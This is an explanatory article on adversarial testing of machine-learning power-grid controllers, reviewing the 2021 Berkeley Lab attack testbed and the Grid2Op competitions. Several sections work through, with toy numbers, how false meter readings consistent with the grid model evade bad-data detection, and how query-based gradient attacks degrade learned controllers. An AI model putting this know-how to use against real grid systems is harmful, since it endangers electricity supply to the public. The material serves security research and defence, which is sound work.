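# Simulation testbeds for the security of machine-learning grid controllers, and the case for releasing attack examples

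## Learned grid controllers, simulation testbeds and attack examples

A learned grid controller is a program, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that takes measurements from an electricity grid and chooses or recommends the next action. Nearly all such controllers run only in simulation, where researchers train them, compare them, and attack them to find out how they fail. A testbed is the simulator together with its grid models, data, tasks and scoring. An attack example is a shared instance of an attack on a learned controller. It can be a recording of altered inputs, the code that generates them, or a second program trained to make the controller fail. Whether researchers should publish attack examples when the target is critical infrastructure depends a good deal on technical details, starting with how a grid behaves.

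### Power flow and the N-1 rule

A transmission operator runs the high-voltage network between power stations and local distribution. Its staff must always keep every line within its thermal limit, voltages in a safe range, and generation equal to demand, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in their survey of the field, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A line above its thermal limit heats up, sags towards the ground and can damage the equipment around it, so disconnecting it is often less harmful than leaving it in service.

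Electricity spreads over all available paths according to physical law, so nobody can send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. A power flow calculation finds the voltage at every substation and the flow on every line, given generation, demand and the way the lines connect. The full alternating-current equations are nonlinear, so for quick work engineers use a linear approximation, called "DC" power flow, that ignores reactive power and voltage limits. In this approximation, the flow on a line equals the difference in voltage angle between its two ends divided by the line's reactance, which is roughly its resistance to alternating current.

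An invented grid with three lines is enough to work with. A power station stands at A, and there are towns at B and C. The lines AB, AC and BC have equal reactance. Power from A to B can take the direct line or the detour through C, and since the detour has twice the reactance, two thirds goes direct and one third goes round. The same holds for C. Adding the two towns together:

- flow on AB = ⅔ × (demand at B) + ⅓ × (demand at C)
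- flow on AC = ⅓ × (demand at B) + ⅔ × (demand at C)
- flow from B to C = ⅓ × (demand at C − demand at B)

Suppose the limits are 45 megawatts (MW) on line AB, 100 MW on AC and 50 MW on BC. When demand is 30 MW at B and 60 MW at C, the lines carry 40, 50 and 10 MW respectively, all within their limits.

If AC fails, all 90 MW moves to AB, which is twice AB's limit. The protection equipment then disconnects AB too, and both towns lose power. Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. (N-0 means that everything is in service.) The toy grid meets N-1 only while total demand stays at or below 45 MW, half of the 90 MW it carried before the failure, so following the rule means leaving capacity idle.

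Suppose instead that nothing fails, but demand at C rises to 90 MW. The flows on AB, AC and BC become 50, 70 and 20 MW, which puts AB at 111% of its limit. The usual remedy is redispatch, paying some generators to produce less and others more. A cheap alternative is topology control, in which the operator relieves overloaded lines by switching lines and rearranging connections at substations. Here, opening BC reduces the flow on AB to 30 MW and raises the flow on AC to 90 MW, both within limits. This works because BC was carrying power for C that had arrived over AB. The drawback is that each town now depends on a single line.

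Rearranging a substation offers many more options than switching lines does. A substation has parallel conductors, called busbars, and operators can split it by moving some of its elements from one busbar to another. With two busbars and ten elements there are 2⁹ = 512 distinct arrangements, and nine such substations have about 2.4 × 10²⁴, including those that would cut something off. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the full optimisation problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves large cases efficiently in general. The argument for learning a controller is that the problem is this hard and that many conventional methods simplify it by using the linear approximation, splitting only a few substations, or treating a single moment in isolation when the real problem runs over hours.

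### One control step

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial, error and reward. The state is the information the controller receives at a given moment. In the toy grid, it consists of demand of 30 and 90 MW, flows of 50, 70 and 20 MW, and the status of the three lines, all closed. The controller's policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. The controller in the toy grid has four possible actions, which are to do nothing or to open one of the three lines.

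If the policy picks "open BC", the simulator recomputes the power flow and returns the next state, with 30 MW on AB and 90 MW on AC, along with a reward, a number the designer defines. A simple choice is one minus the loading of the most heavily loaded line, where loading is flow divided by limit. That line is now AC, at 0.90, so the reward is 0.10. Doing nothing would have given −0.11. Opening AB, the obvious candidate because it was the overloaded line, would have put 120 MW on AC and given −0.20.

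Training aims at the sum of rewards over a whole run, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor γ slightly below one. One common learning rule keeps an estimate V of that sum for every state and corrects it after each step:

V(state) ← V(state) + α × [reward + γ × V(next state) − V(state)]

If V was 1 for the old state and 2 for the new one, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.1 + 1.8 − 1 = 0.9 and the estimate rises to 1.09. Other methods adjust the policy directly. In either case, a neural network replaces the table of values, since a real grid has too many states to list. The network's outputs are approximations, including for states it was not trained on, and attacks exploit this.

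### State estimation and bad-data detection

Control rooms do not simply believe their meters. Readings contain noise, some arrive late, and now and then a sensor breaks. State estimation is the routine that finds the grid state that best fits all the readings together. Write z for the list of readings, x for the unknown state (the voltage angles, in the linear approximation) and h(x) for the readings that state x would produce. The estimator picks the x that minimises

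J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the expected error of meter i, so that accurate meters count for more. The leftover differences z − h(x) are the residuals. Bad-data detection tests them. If J stays above a statistical threshold even at the best fit, some reading must be wrong, and the largest residual relative to its expected size usually identifies which.

The test works because there are more readings than unknowns. Suppose the toy grid has six meters, which measure the power station's output, the demand of each town and the three line flows. The only unknowns are the angles at B and C, measured relative to A. If someone changes only the reading on AB, from 50 to 40 MW, the readings at B no longer balance, because they show 40 MW coming in while 30 MW goes to the town and 20 MW leaves for C. This mismatch makes the residuals jump, which sets off the alarm.

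False readings pass the residual check if they are consistent with the grid model. In the linear approximation, h(x) is a matrix H times x. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings z, for any vector c, the estimate shifts by exactly c and the residuals don't change, because z + Hc − H(x + c) = z − Hx. In the toy grid, the false readings could describe a day on which C needs 60 MW, with flows of 40, 50 and 10 and a station output of 90. The attacker has to change five of the six readings together and must know the grid model.

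Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, treat the constraints on doctored data as the main difference between attacking a grid application and attacking an image classifier. A doctored image has to fool human eyes, while doctored grid data must obey physical laws and get past both the operator and the existing detectors. A study that alters a controller's inputs without these constraints measures how sensitive the controller is. Its results are an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on what an attacker could do through real measurements.

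### Two kinds of attack and two levels of access

An observation attack changes the readings the controller receives without changing the grid. In the toy grid with 90 MW of demand at C, AB carries 50 MW, but the consistent false readings show the controller a loading of 0.89 on AB, which calls for no action. AB stays overloaded until protection disconnects it. All 120 MW then flows through AC, which can carry only 100 MW, so AC disconnects too. Opening BC was a good action available throughout, and the same controller might well have taken it with true readings. An attacker may not even need a subtle attack on the neural network to get this result. Van der Sar and colleagues report that most published controllers stay idle until the loading on some line passes a set threshold, so a false reading below that threshold keeps the neural network from running at all.

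A line-disconnection attack physically changes the grid by removing a line from service. If it removes AB under the same demand, AC carries 120 MW. The controller's readings are all accurate, but no switching can solve the problem, so someone has to cut 20 MW of demand. If C needed only 60 MW, the same attack would leave AC at 90 MW and require no response. The damage therefore depends on the grid's spare capacity as well as the controller's skill, and a count of failures under line-disconnection attacks means little without knowing how many of the situations had a solution.

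The defences also differ. Better detectors and cross-checks on measurements help against false observations but not against the loss of a line. To guard against that loss, the controller has to keep the grid in a state that can survive it, which is the N-1 idea. Grid2Op, which the French transmission operator RTE publishes, is a simulator that sets only an N-0 task by default. Van der Sar and colleagues describe adding an opponent that attacks lines as a way to make controllers act more securely.

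Either attack can be made with more or less knowledge of the controller. In the white-box case, the attacker has the controller's internal parameters and can compute how each small change of input would shift the output, which makes the search for a damaging change fast. In the black-box case, the attacker can at most supply inputs and observe outputs. An attacker who can query the controller can narrow this gap through model extraction, which Zhang and colleagues describe as inferring a model's parameters and structure from its responses to queries. The attacker can then build a white-box attack on the copy, and that attack may transfer, meaning that it also works against the original controller. White-box access to the controller is separate from knowledge of the grid. The attacker who composed the consistent lie above needed the matrix H but no information about the neural network.

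Zhang and colleagues also cover poisoning, where the attacker contaminates the training data so that the finished model goes wrong later. It is the hardest of these attacks to compute, because the attacker must work out what the model would have learned from each candidate poisoned example.

### What a release can contain

"Releasing the attack" can mean several things, and people who disagree about publication may have different ones in mind.

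| Part | What it holds | What another researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The program that computes the grid's response to each action | Run new experiments of any kind |
| Grid data | Lines, limits, and series of demand and generation | Recreate the same situations |
| Trained controller | The network's parameters and the rules around it | Test the same target, with white-box access |
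| Recorded attacks | Altered inputs, or a list of lines and the times of their removal | Replay what happened |
| Attack code | The program that generates attacks | Build new attacks, also on other controllers |
| Trained adversary | A policy trained by reinforcement learning to make a given controller fail | Pit it against other controllers on the same grid |

Only the last three are attack examples, but they are of little use without the first three. If the grid is unnamed and the controller is unavailable, a list of altered readings shows that an attack once worked, but researchers can't use it to run further tests.

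Recorded observation attacks also become outdated quickly, because grid control is sequential. Once a modified controller takes a different action from the original, the real flows diverge from the recorded ones, and every later entry in the file distorts a state that no longer exists. A recorded line-disconnection attack stays usable for longer, since "remove AB at noon" means the same thing whatever the controller did that morning. To test a defence properly, researchers need an adaptive attack, one rebuilt against the defended controller, which requires the attack code or enough detail to rewrite it. A description in a paper may not be enough. Van der Sar and colleagues complain that even for the controllers themselves, public code often leaves the reasons for design choices unclear, which makes reproducing earlier work slow and laborious.

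Grid data needs a separate judgement because, although a synthetic grid reveals nothing about a real network, a file taken from an operator's own model might.

### Where learned controllers work today

Reinforcement learning controls some real energy equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the public cases: an automatic tuner on four gas turbines, cooling systems in commercial buildings and data centres, and combustion control at four coal-fired plants in China. Live experiments by DeepMind and Google at two buildings produced savings of about 9% and 13%. The coal-plant trials lasted 60 to 90 minutes and raised combustion efficiency by at most about half a percent. In all these cases, the effects of a mistake stay within one plant or building. Su and colleagues advise against using reinforcement learning for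 central grid dispatch, because even a controller trained with safety constraints may occasionally breach them. They also rule it out for protection relays, which have to respond within milliseconds to every kind of fault. They do consider topology control a suitable use.

Nearly all the evidence from transmission control rooms concerns tools that advise operators. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually thorough account of one such tool at TenneT, the Dutch operator, which contains no trained controller. The tool covers a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. It runs linear N-0 and N-1 power flows for every arrangement in scope and keeps those that stay within limits for long stretches of the next day. A shortest-path search links these arrangements into daily plans. The tool then narrows the plans to 20 to 30 and runs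 the full alternating-current calculation on those, and the operator chooses among them. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. But the first deployment used a fixed shortlist of plans, to be revised perhaps once a month, partly because the computation was slow and partly because operators cannot absorb a new set of unfamiliar plans every day.

TenneT has since moved closer to machine learning. A case study by LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation for the power sector, lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among the operator's measures against congestion. The phrase could equally describe a learned shortcut inside a conventional search or a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence that learned controllers are in live use.

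RTE's documented work is testing. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project whose partners include RTE and TenneT, planned to integrate its software components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, became open source in June. *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Jones, 2026) describes an interface that operators use to assess the state of the grid and the software's recommendations. German work is at a similar stage. Reinforcement learning is one of four approaches to congestion in the research project *InnOpTEM*, whose results serve mainly as decision support. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* names a control-room recommender as a future aim.

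NESO, Britain's system operator, counts 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with topology optimisation "partially developed and operational". Most of that appears to be conventional optimisation, since NESO puts only a handful of operators in the early stages of implementing machine learning and describes current tools as confined to test environments or limited control-room support. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that can assist operators with "real-time insights and recommendations".

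The learned controllers nearest to live use on transmission grids recommend actions to a human operator, who decides whether to take them. This limits what an attack on the controller alone could do, though perhaps by less than one would hope. The operator can reject a strange recommendation, but if false readings have passed state estimation, the operator's screen shows the same false readings and the bad recommendation will look sensible. The human check is strongest where the operator knows things that the measurements do not contain. To gather that knowledge, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed arrangements, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and turned the answers into formal constraints.

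Utilities have not yet settled how much autonomy to allow AI systems. In North America, the research institute EPRI has started an initiative to assess these systems before they enter grid operations, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Its planned risk framework will set out failure modes and levels of autonomy. The founding members include the grid operators PJM and MISO and the reliability organisation NERC.

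## The Berkeley Lab release of 2021

In October 2021, Yize Chen, Daniel Arnold, Yuanyuan Shi and Sean Peisert published a preprint, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, along with a testbed and attack examples, which they offered "for future research on machine learning security". The four were working on a project at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre in California. They wrote the paper because they thought researchers were proposing reinforcement learning for emergency control, voltage control, household demand response and battery management, but had paid less attention to what it would take to run such controllers safely.

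Berkeley Lab expresses concern about sabotage through tainted training data or specially crafted inputs on its page for the wider project, *Securing Automated, Adaptive Learning-Driven Cyber-Physical System Processes*. The 2021 paper is about attacks with crafted inputs, which start after the controllers have finished training.

### A layer between simulator and controller

Chen, Arnold and colleagues put a layer between the simulator and the controller. It intercepts each set of readings, alters the numbers within a fixed limit and passes them to the controller. The controller's action goes back to the simulator, which calculates the next state from the true condition of the grid, so this is purely an observation attack. The same layer can work with many controllers and grids because it doesn't require rewriting the simulator or the controller.

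The layer can pursue either of two goals. An attacker who wants to distort the action looks for altered readings that push the controller's output as far as possible from what it would have been. An attacker who wants to steer the grid has a particular bad state in mind, such as an overvoltage, and looks for readings that lead the controller to bring it about. Write s for the true readings, s̃ for the altered ones, π for the controller's policy, f for the grid's response to an action, and s* for the state the attacker wants. The two goals are then:

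- distort the action: make the distance between π(s̃) and π(s) as large as possible
- steer the grid: make the distance between f(s, π(s̃)) and s* as small as possible

In the second expression, the controller chooses an action for s̃, but the grid responds to it from its true state s. The attacker therefore needs some idea of how the grid reacts to actions (f), which isn't necessary for distorting the action.

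### Estimating a gradient from queries

The 2021 attack is black-box, so it has to estimate how each reading affects the output by asking the controller questions. For each reading in turn, the attacker submits one version with that reading slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ [L(s + δeᵢ) − L(s − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

Here L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, δ is a small step, and eᵢ means that only reading i changes. Together, the gᵢ form the estimated gradient.

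A controller with two inputs is enough to follow the whole procedure. Suppose its action is a = 2x − y, a formula the attacker does not know. The true readings are x = 1.00 and y = 0.80, so the action is 1.20. The attacker may change each reading by at most 0.05 and wants the action to be as high as possible. With δ = 0.01, the attacker needs four queries:

| Query | x | y | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
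| x raised | 1.01 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| x lowered | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| y raised | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| y lowered | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.21 |

The estimate for x is (1.22 − 1.18) / 0.02 = 2, and for y it is (1.19 − 1.21) / 0.02 = −1. The attacker uses only the signs, moving x up to its limit and y down to its limit. The altered readings are (1.05, 0.75), and the action becomes 2.10 − 0.75 = 1.35. The sizes of the gradient entries don't matter because each reading has its own limit and the attacker has no reason to stop short of it.

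A neural network is nonlinear, so a gradient measured at the true readings may be inaccurate a little further away. Projected gradient descent (or ascent, when the attacker wants to raise the network's output) addresses this by estimating the gradient again after each short step. The attacker also moves any reading that has passed its limit back to that limit. With steps of 0.02 and an upper limit of 1.05, x would go from 1.00 to 1.02, then 1.04, then 1.06, which the projection cuts back to 1.05.

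An experiment of this kind also needs random noise as a control, because an attack that does no more damage than noise has not revealed a weakness in the controller. If the attacker of the toy controller picked the two signs by tossing coins, the action would be 1.35, 1.25, 1.15 or 1.05, and the average change would be zero. The gap between the gradient attack and random noise widens with the number of inputs. With 100 readings of equal weight, the gradient attack makes all 100 small pushes in the same direction, while random signs mostly cancel and typically leave a net push equal to about ten of them.

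A larger change in the action is not always more harmful, because the direction of the change also matters. Suppose the action a sets the voltage at the end of a feeder to 0.90 + 0.10a times its nominal value, and the upper limit is 1.03. Without an attack, the voltage is 1.02. With the altered readings above, it rises to 1.035, over the limit. If the attacker had reversed both signs, the action would have fallen by the same amount, to 1.05, and the voltage would have been 1.005, under the limit. The attacker needs to know something about the grid to choose the harmful direction.

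### The test grids

Chen, Arnold and colleagues ran the attack on two grids in Gym-ANM, one with six buses (the points where lines and equipment connect) and one with 39. They also ran it on a task from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of transmission-grid competitions built on Grid2Op.

Gym-ANM is a free simulator of distribution networks, the local grids that bring power from the transmission system to customers. Henry and Ernst (2021) designed it so that machine-learning researchers could work on these networks without long training in power engineering. "ANM" stands for active network management, which means adjusting generators, loads and storage to keep lines and voltages within limits while wasting little energy. In the pictured example, a line is at 104% of its capacity, and the controller is reducing the output of two renewable generators and discharging a battery.

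Each step begins with the simulator drawing new values for demand and for the most that each renewable generator could produce. It then trims the controller's requested action to what the equipment can do, and updates the power flows, voltages and battery charge. Finally it computes the reward:

reward = −(ΔE + λφ), cut off at ±r_clip

ΔE is the energy lost during the step, including renewable output that the controller held back. The term φ is a penalty for breaking operating limits, λ is the weight on that penalty, and r_clip prevents any single step from dominating the total. A good controller scores slightly below zero.

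The framework came with one ready-made task, the six-bus ANM6-Easy, and instructions for building others. The Berkeley Lab team therefore presumably built the 39-bus task itself, which matters to anyone trying to repeat the experiment.

On the 39-bus grid, the team attacked two learned controllers. One was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each update to the policy small. The other was trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which adjusts the policy according to whether an action turned out better than a running estimate had predicted. For comparison, the team also attacked a model predictive controller, which is not trained. At every step, it uses a mathematical model of the grid to find the best plan for the next several steps, carries out the first move and plans again. The tests used 200 samples, and the random-noise control used arbitrary changes instead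 of computed ones.

### What happened to the rewards

| Task and controller | Average reward, unattacked | Average reward, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −8.21 |
| 39 buses, model predictive control | −1.41 | −2.44 |
| L2RPN task | 202.38 | 42.14 |

The most informative comparison in the paper is between A2C and model predictive control. Without an attack, they score almost the same, at −1.42 and −1.41. Under attack, the A2C controller loses 6.79 points and the model predictive controller loses 1.03. Good average scores on ordinary tests evidently did not indicate how the learned controller would behave on readings chosen to degrade its performance.

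A plausible reason for the difference is that a controller that solves the grid equations afresh finds a good plan for its estimate of the grid's state. If that estimate is nearly right, the plan tends to be nearly right too. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a neural network will respond as smoothly to small errors. But the model predictive controller also has the advantage of starting with a model of the grid, while the learned controllers have to learn everything by trial and error. Henry and Ernst likewise note that the method, as they use it, comes close to the best possible performance if the model is accurate and the planning horizon is long.

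The attack may also work better against neural networks than against optimisers. An optimiser's best plan often sits at an equipment limit, where a small probe doesn't change it. For example, a controller might set its action to 2x − y + 0.10, capped at 1.20. At the true readings the formula gives 1.30, so the action is 1.20. Probes of 0.01 leave the action at the cap, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack fails, even though the readings (0.95, 0.85) would lower the action to 1.15. If Chen, Arnold and colleagues used the same probes on the model predictive controller, some of its apparent robustness could come from this effect. An adaptive attack with larger probes, or a random search, would be a fairer test.

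### How much weight the numbers can bear

The L2RPN result is the weakest, although it looks the most dramatic, with 79% of the reward lost. Even without an attack, the controller kept the grid running for only about 18 five-minute steps, or 90 minutes. It earned roughly 11 points of reward per step, so the attacked score of 42.14 corresponds to failure after about four steps. No operator would consider a controller that fails so quickly, and we learn little about controllers that work by making it fail sooner. Chen and Shi could have chosen a better target, such as the controllers from the competition itself that Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*.

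The 39-bus averages come with large spreads. With 200 independent samples in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two averages is one tenth of the standard deviation of a single sample (the square root of 2/200). PPO's fall of 12.53 would stand out even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 50, but the model predictive controller's fall of 1.03 would be hard to tell from chance once the standard deviation passed about 5. This uncertainty matters little for the main comparison, since a smaller true fall would only increase the contrast with the learned controllers. However, samples from the same simulated day resemble one another, so the effective number may be well below 200. More samples also cannot show whether a PPO controller trained from a different random start would be equally fragile.

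The average reward also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. A mean of −8.21 could come from an A2C controller that does somewhat badly on every sample, or from one that scores its usual −1.42 on 180 samples and about −69 on the other 20. The second pattern is quite possible because λ multiplies every breach of a limit, and an operator would care about it far more. Because of this multiplier, it is also impossible to tell a slightly wasteful controller from a dangerous one by the reward alone. If λ were 1,000, for example, a penalty term of just 0.0125 would account for PPO's entire fall.

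In the control test on 39 buses, random noise unexpectedly improved PPO's average reward. Given the spreads, this may be chance. If it is real, the PPO controller was choosing poor actions on true readings, and noise sometimes led it to better ones. Its unattacked score of −2.91, about twice as bad as A2C's, fits that explanation. Either way, PPO is an unreliable baseline, and the size of its collapse can't be assumed to be typical. The control still supports the paper's central claim. Noise did no harm on average while computed changes did a great deal, so the direction of the changes caused the damage.

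Another limitation is that the team ran no bad-data detector, so the altered readings didn't have to agree with one another. The toy controller gives an idea of how much this helps an attacker. Let x be the power flowing into a substation and y the power flowing out, with a town in between drawing 0.20. The altered readings (1.05, 0.75) imply that the town draws 0.30. If the town's own meter still reads 0.20, a detector should notice the contradiction and raise an alarm. An attacker who can't alter that meter has to move x and y together, to (1.05, 0.85), which raises the action only to 1.25 and the voltage to 1.025, within its limit. An attacker who can also alter the town's meter, with the same allowance of 0.05, can raise the action to 1.30, which brings the voltage exactly to its limit. In both cases, the detector prevents an attack that would otherwise succeed.

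Gym-ANM makes this problem easy to overlook. The state that Henry and Ernst define consists of the power each device puts in or takes out, the battery charge, the available renewable output and some extra information such as the time of day. All the voltages and line flows can be calculated from these numbers. If a controller reads only these numbers, a detector has almost nothing to cross-check, whereas a real control room also meters the flows. The rewards in the table therefore measure how sensitive the controllers are, not what an intruder could achieve.

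*SAVER* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021), by the same four authors, appeared the following month and added a safety layer to the output of a learned voltage controller. When the controller proposes an action, the layer projects it onto the set of actions that keep voltages within bounds. In the toy case, it would reduce 1.35 to 1.30, which holds the voltage at 1.03. *SAVER* states that the layer guarantees safe voltages and works with several learning algorithms. However, the layer is meant to stop the controller's own mistakes, and a projection generally needs the grid's current condition to determine which actions are safe. If it uses the same false readings as the controller, it may let through an action that is unsafe on the real grid.

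### Is this "minimal information"?

The paper describes its attacker as having "minimal information". That is fair with respect to the neural network, since the attacker has none of its parameters and needs only the controller's outputs for chosen inputs.

The attack otherwise assumes extensive access. To compute the altered readings, the layer needs every true reading at every step, and it must be able to overwrite them before they reach the controller. Hardest of all, it must be able to submit hypothetical readings to the controller and observe the responses many times between real decisions. For a Gym-ANM grid with seven devices, including two renewable generators and one battery, the state has 18 entries when the time of day is the only extra variable. One gradient estimate takes 36 queries, and ten rounds of refinement take 360. A computer can run these in seconds, so the attack's feasibility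 depends on whether anyone outside the control room could submit queries at all.

An attacker might get around this by obtaining a copy of the controller and querying it elsewhere, but a copy is hardly minimal information either. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) have the same difficulty when they reuse the method in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. They concentrate on false inputs partly because they assume the AI model is inside secure IT systems, yet their gradient estimate depends on querying that model. Developing the attack on a substitute controller and transferring it to the real one is more realistic, but the 2021 attack would need testing in that form before anyone could say how it performs with very little information.

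The method is still useful to developers testing their own controllers, who have all the access the attack requires. The black-box form is a convenience for them, because it works on any controller that accepts readings and returns an action, whether or not it is a neural network.

### The code and who has used it

A footnote in the paper gives a GitHub address for the code, but I could not confirm that the repository still exists. Searches do not find it, and Berkeley Lab's project page lists the paper only as a preprint and doesn't mention code. This doesn't prove that anyone removed the repository. Its contents are just as uncertain, beyond the paper's description of a testbed with attack examples. With the paper alone, another team could rewrite the attack in an afternoon, but to check the 39-bus figures they would have to rebuild the simulated grid and train new controllers. A different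 result would be hard to interpret.

The underlying simulator, gym-anm, has lasted better. Its documentation was still online in June 2026. In March 2026, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed it under the permissive MIT licence, with 167 stars and 35 copies made by other users. A researcher can therefore still run the six-bus task and put a newly written attack layer in front of it.

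Later papers show more use of the idea than of the released files. Tjhay and colleagues used the gradient estimate and the projected descent to test controllers against the requirements of the EU's AI Act, but changed the objective to lowering the value the controller assigns to its best action. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) cites the Berkeley Lab work but takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a general library, and runs them in CityLearn, a simulator of energy use in buildings. A big change in the action may be harmless, so in the paper's most damaging approach the researchers first train a second controller on the negative of the victim's reward, so that it learns which action would be worst at each moment. They then search for altered readings that make the victim choose that action.

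## Grid2Op and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The L2RPN task in the Berkeley Lab tests comes from a series of competitions that RTE began in 2019 to draw machine-learning researchers into transmission-grid control. Since 2020 the competitions have run on RTE's open simulator, Grid2Op, and the organisers have added an opponent that takes lines out of service.

### One step in Grid2Op

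An episode covers some stretch of grid operation, often a week or a month, in five-minute steps. Demand and available generation follow a prepared file, so different controllers can face the same conditions. Each step goes as follows:

1. The controller receives the current state, which includes generation, demand, the loading of every line and the way the elements connect.
2. It chooses an action. It can do nothing, switch a line, rearrange a substation, or adjust generators and batteries.
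3. The simulator checks whether the action is legal. By default, a controller may change only one line and one substation per step, and must then leave them alone for a cooldown period.
4. The simulator solves the full alternating-current power flow with the new demand and generation.
5. It disconnects any line whose overload has lasted too long.
6. If a customer or generator has lost its connection, the episode ends in "game over".

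In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) distinguish illegal actions from ambiguous ones. Reconnecting a line under maintenance is illegal because the current situation rules it out. Connecting element 999 is ambiguous if the grid has no such element, since the action would never make sense.

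Under the default settings that van der Sar and colleagues list, a line can stay overloaded for three steps before it disconnects. A line above 150% of its limit disconnects immediately, and a line disconnected by overload can't be reconnected for ten steps. In the toy grid with 90 MW of demand at C, the controller would therefore have 15 minutes to open BC before AB disconnects and the cascade begins.

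Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues write that Grid2Op also ends an episode when the grid breaks the N-1 rule. Van der Sar and colleagues instead describe the default rules as N-0, and most published results would be impossible if Grid2Op enforced N-1 this way.

Grid2Op also lets a controller simulate an action before taking it. Ten of the twelve competition entries that van der Sar and colleagues compare do this. In a typical entry, a neural network proposes promising actions, the simulator tests them, and fixed rules handle routine jobs such as reconnecting lines. An attack on such an entry therefore tests the whole combination, and a failure does not necessarily come from the neural network.

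### What the simulator leaves out

The controller's observation comes straight from the power flow calculation. There are no meters, communication links or state estimation in between, so the standard set-up can't show whether false readings would get past a control room's checks. The simulator also controls voltage and balances generation with demand.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) lists further gaps between Grid2Op and real grids. The team included staff from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's system operator. Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of buses, while the largest standard Grid2Op network has 118 substations, and its demand and generation data are synthetic. Real operators can't connect every element to every busbar. They also do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating, whereas the simulator disconnects an overheating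 line after a delay. Westerbeck and colleagues (2026) took a step towards closing the gap on switching by turning operators' objections into formal constraints.

### The competitions and their scoring

The first competition, in 2019, used a 14-substation grid and an older simulator. In spring 2020 the organisers moved to 36 substations, about a third of the IEEE 118-bus grid, a standard synthetic test network. A second 2020 contest, held with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, had two tracks. The adaptability track used the whole 118-substation grid with a growing share of renewables. The robustness track kept the 36 substations and added an opponent that could attack ten of the 59 lines. In 2021, controllers also had to raise an alarm when they were heading for failure, with a limit on how often they could do so. The contests of 2022 and 2023 added batteries and far more renewable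 power.

Entrants submitted their controllers as code, and the organisers ran them on scenarios the entrants had not seen, so that a controller could not do well just by memorising what works in particular scenarios. Scores ranged from −100 to 100. A controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than a controller that never acts, and 80 for keeping the grid running to the end, with up to 20 more points for low operating costs.

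An average score doesn't show how often the grid failed. For example, a controller that scores 85 on each of the 18 scenarios it finishes and −10 on each of the six it fails averages about 61. That would be a very good score in the robustness track, but grid operators would be alarmed by a controller that failed in a quarter of scenarios.

Most of the leading controllers are public, many in a package that accompanies Grid2Op, and later teams have made good use of them. The runner-up in the robustness track, Binbinchen, searched the full list of actions for a useful subset of 208, trained a network to imitate the search, and refined it by reinforcement learning. Other researchers extended the subset to 508 by adding actions that stay safe if a further line fails, and the score rose from 46.89 to 49.12. The top two entries of 2023 built on that version.

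Publication has been inconsistent, though. Van der Sar and colleagues found no paper by any of the 2021 winners, and changes to Grid2Op can make older controllers hard to run. Still, the public entries give researchers who study attacks a set of capable controllers that anyone can download and attack, which the Berkeley Lab experiments lacked.

### The built-in opponent

Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the opponent they designed at RTE for the robustness track. Once every 24 hours, at a random time, it disconnects a line for four hours. It picks the line at random, with probability proportional to the line's current loading divided by its average loading. Suppose it is choosing between two lines. Line 1 usually runs at 40% of its limit and is now at 60%, while line 2 is at its usual 80%. The ratios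 are 1.5 and 1, so the opponent picks line 1 with 60% probability, although line 2 is more heavily loaded. This weighting makes the opponent more likely to attack a line when losing it is dangerous, without always hitting the same few lines.

In theory, the strongest opponent is the policy that minimises the controller's total reward, and a controller that withstands it would withstand any weaker one. Omnes and colleagues did not try to train such an opponent because this required a range of reliable controllers to train it against. They also made the task easier by choosing ten lines that maintenance crews take out of service anyway.

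They then ran leading controllers from both 2020 contests with and without the opponent. The last two rows are simple baselines.

| Controller | Origin | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Robustness track | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Robustness track | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | Robustness track | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | Spring 2020 contest | 58.21 | 19.10 |
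| Reconnects lines only | Simple baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Never acts | Simple baseline | 0 | 0 |

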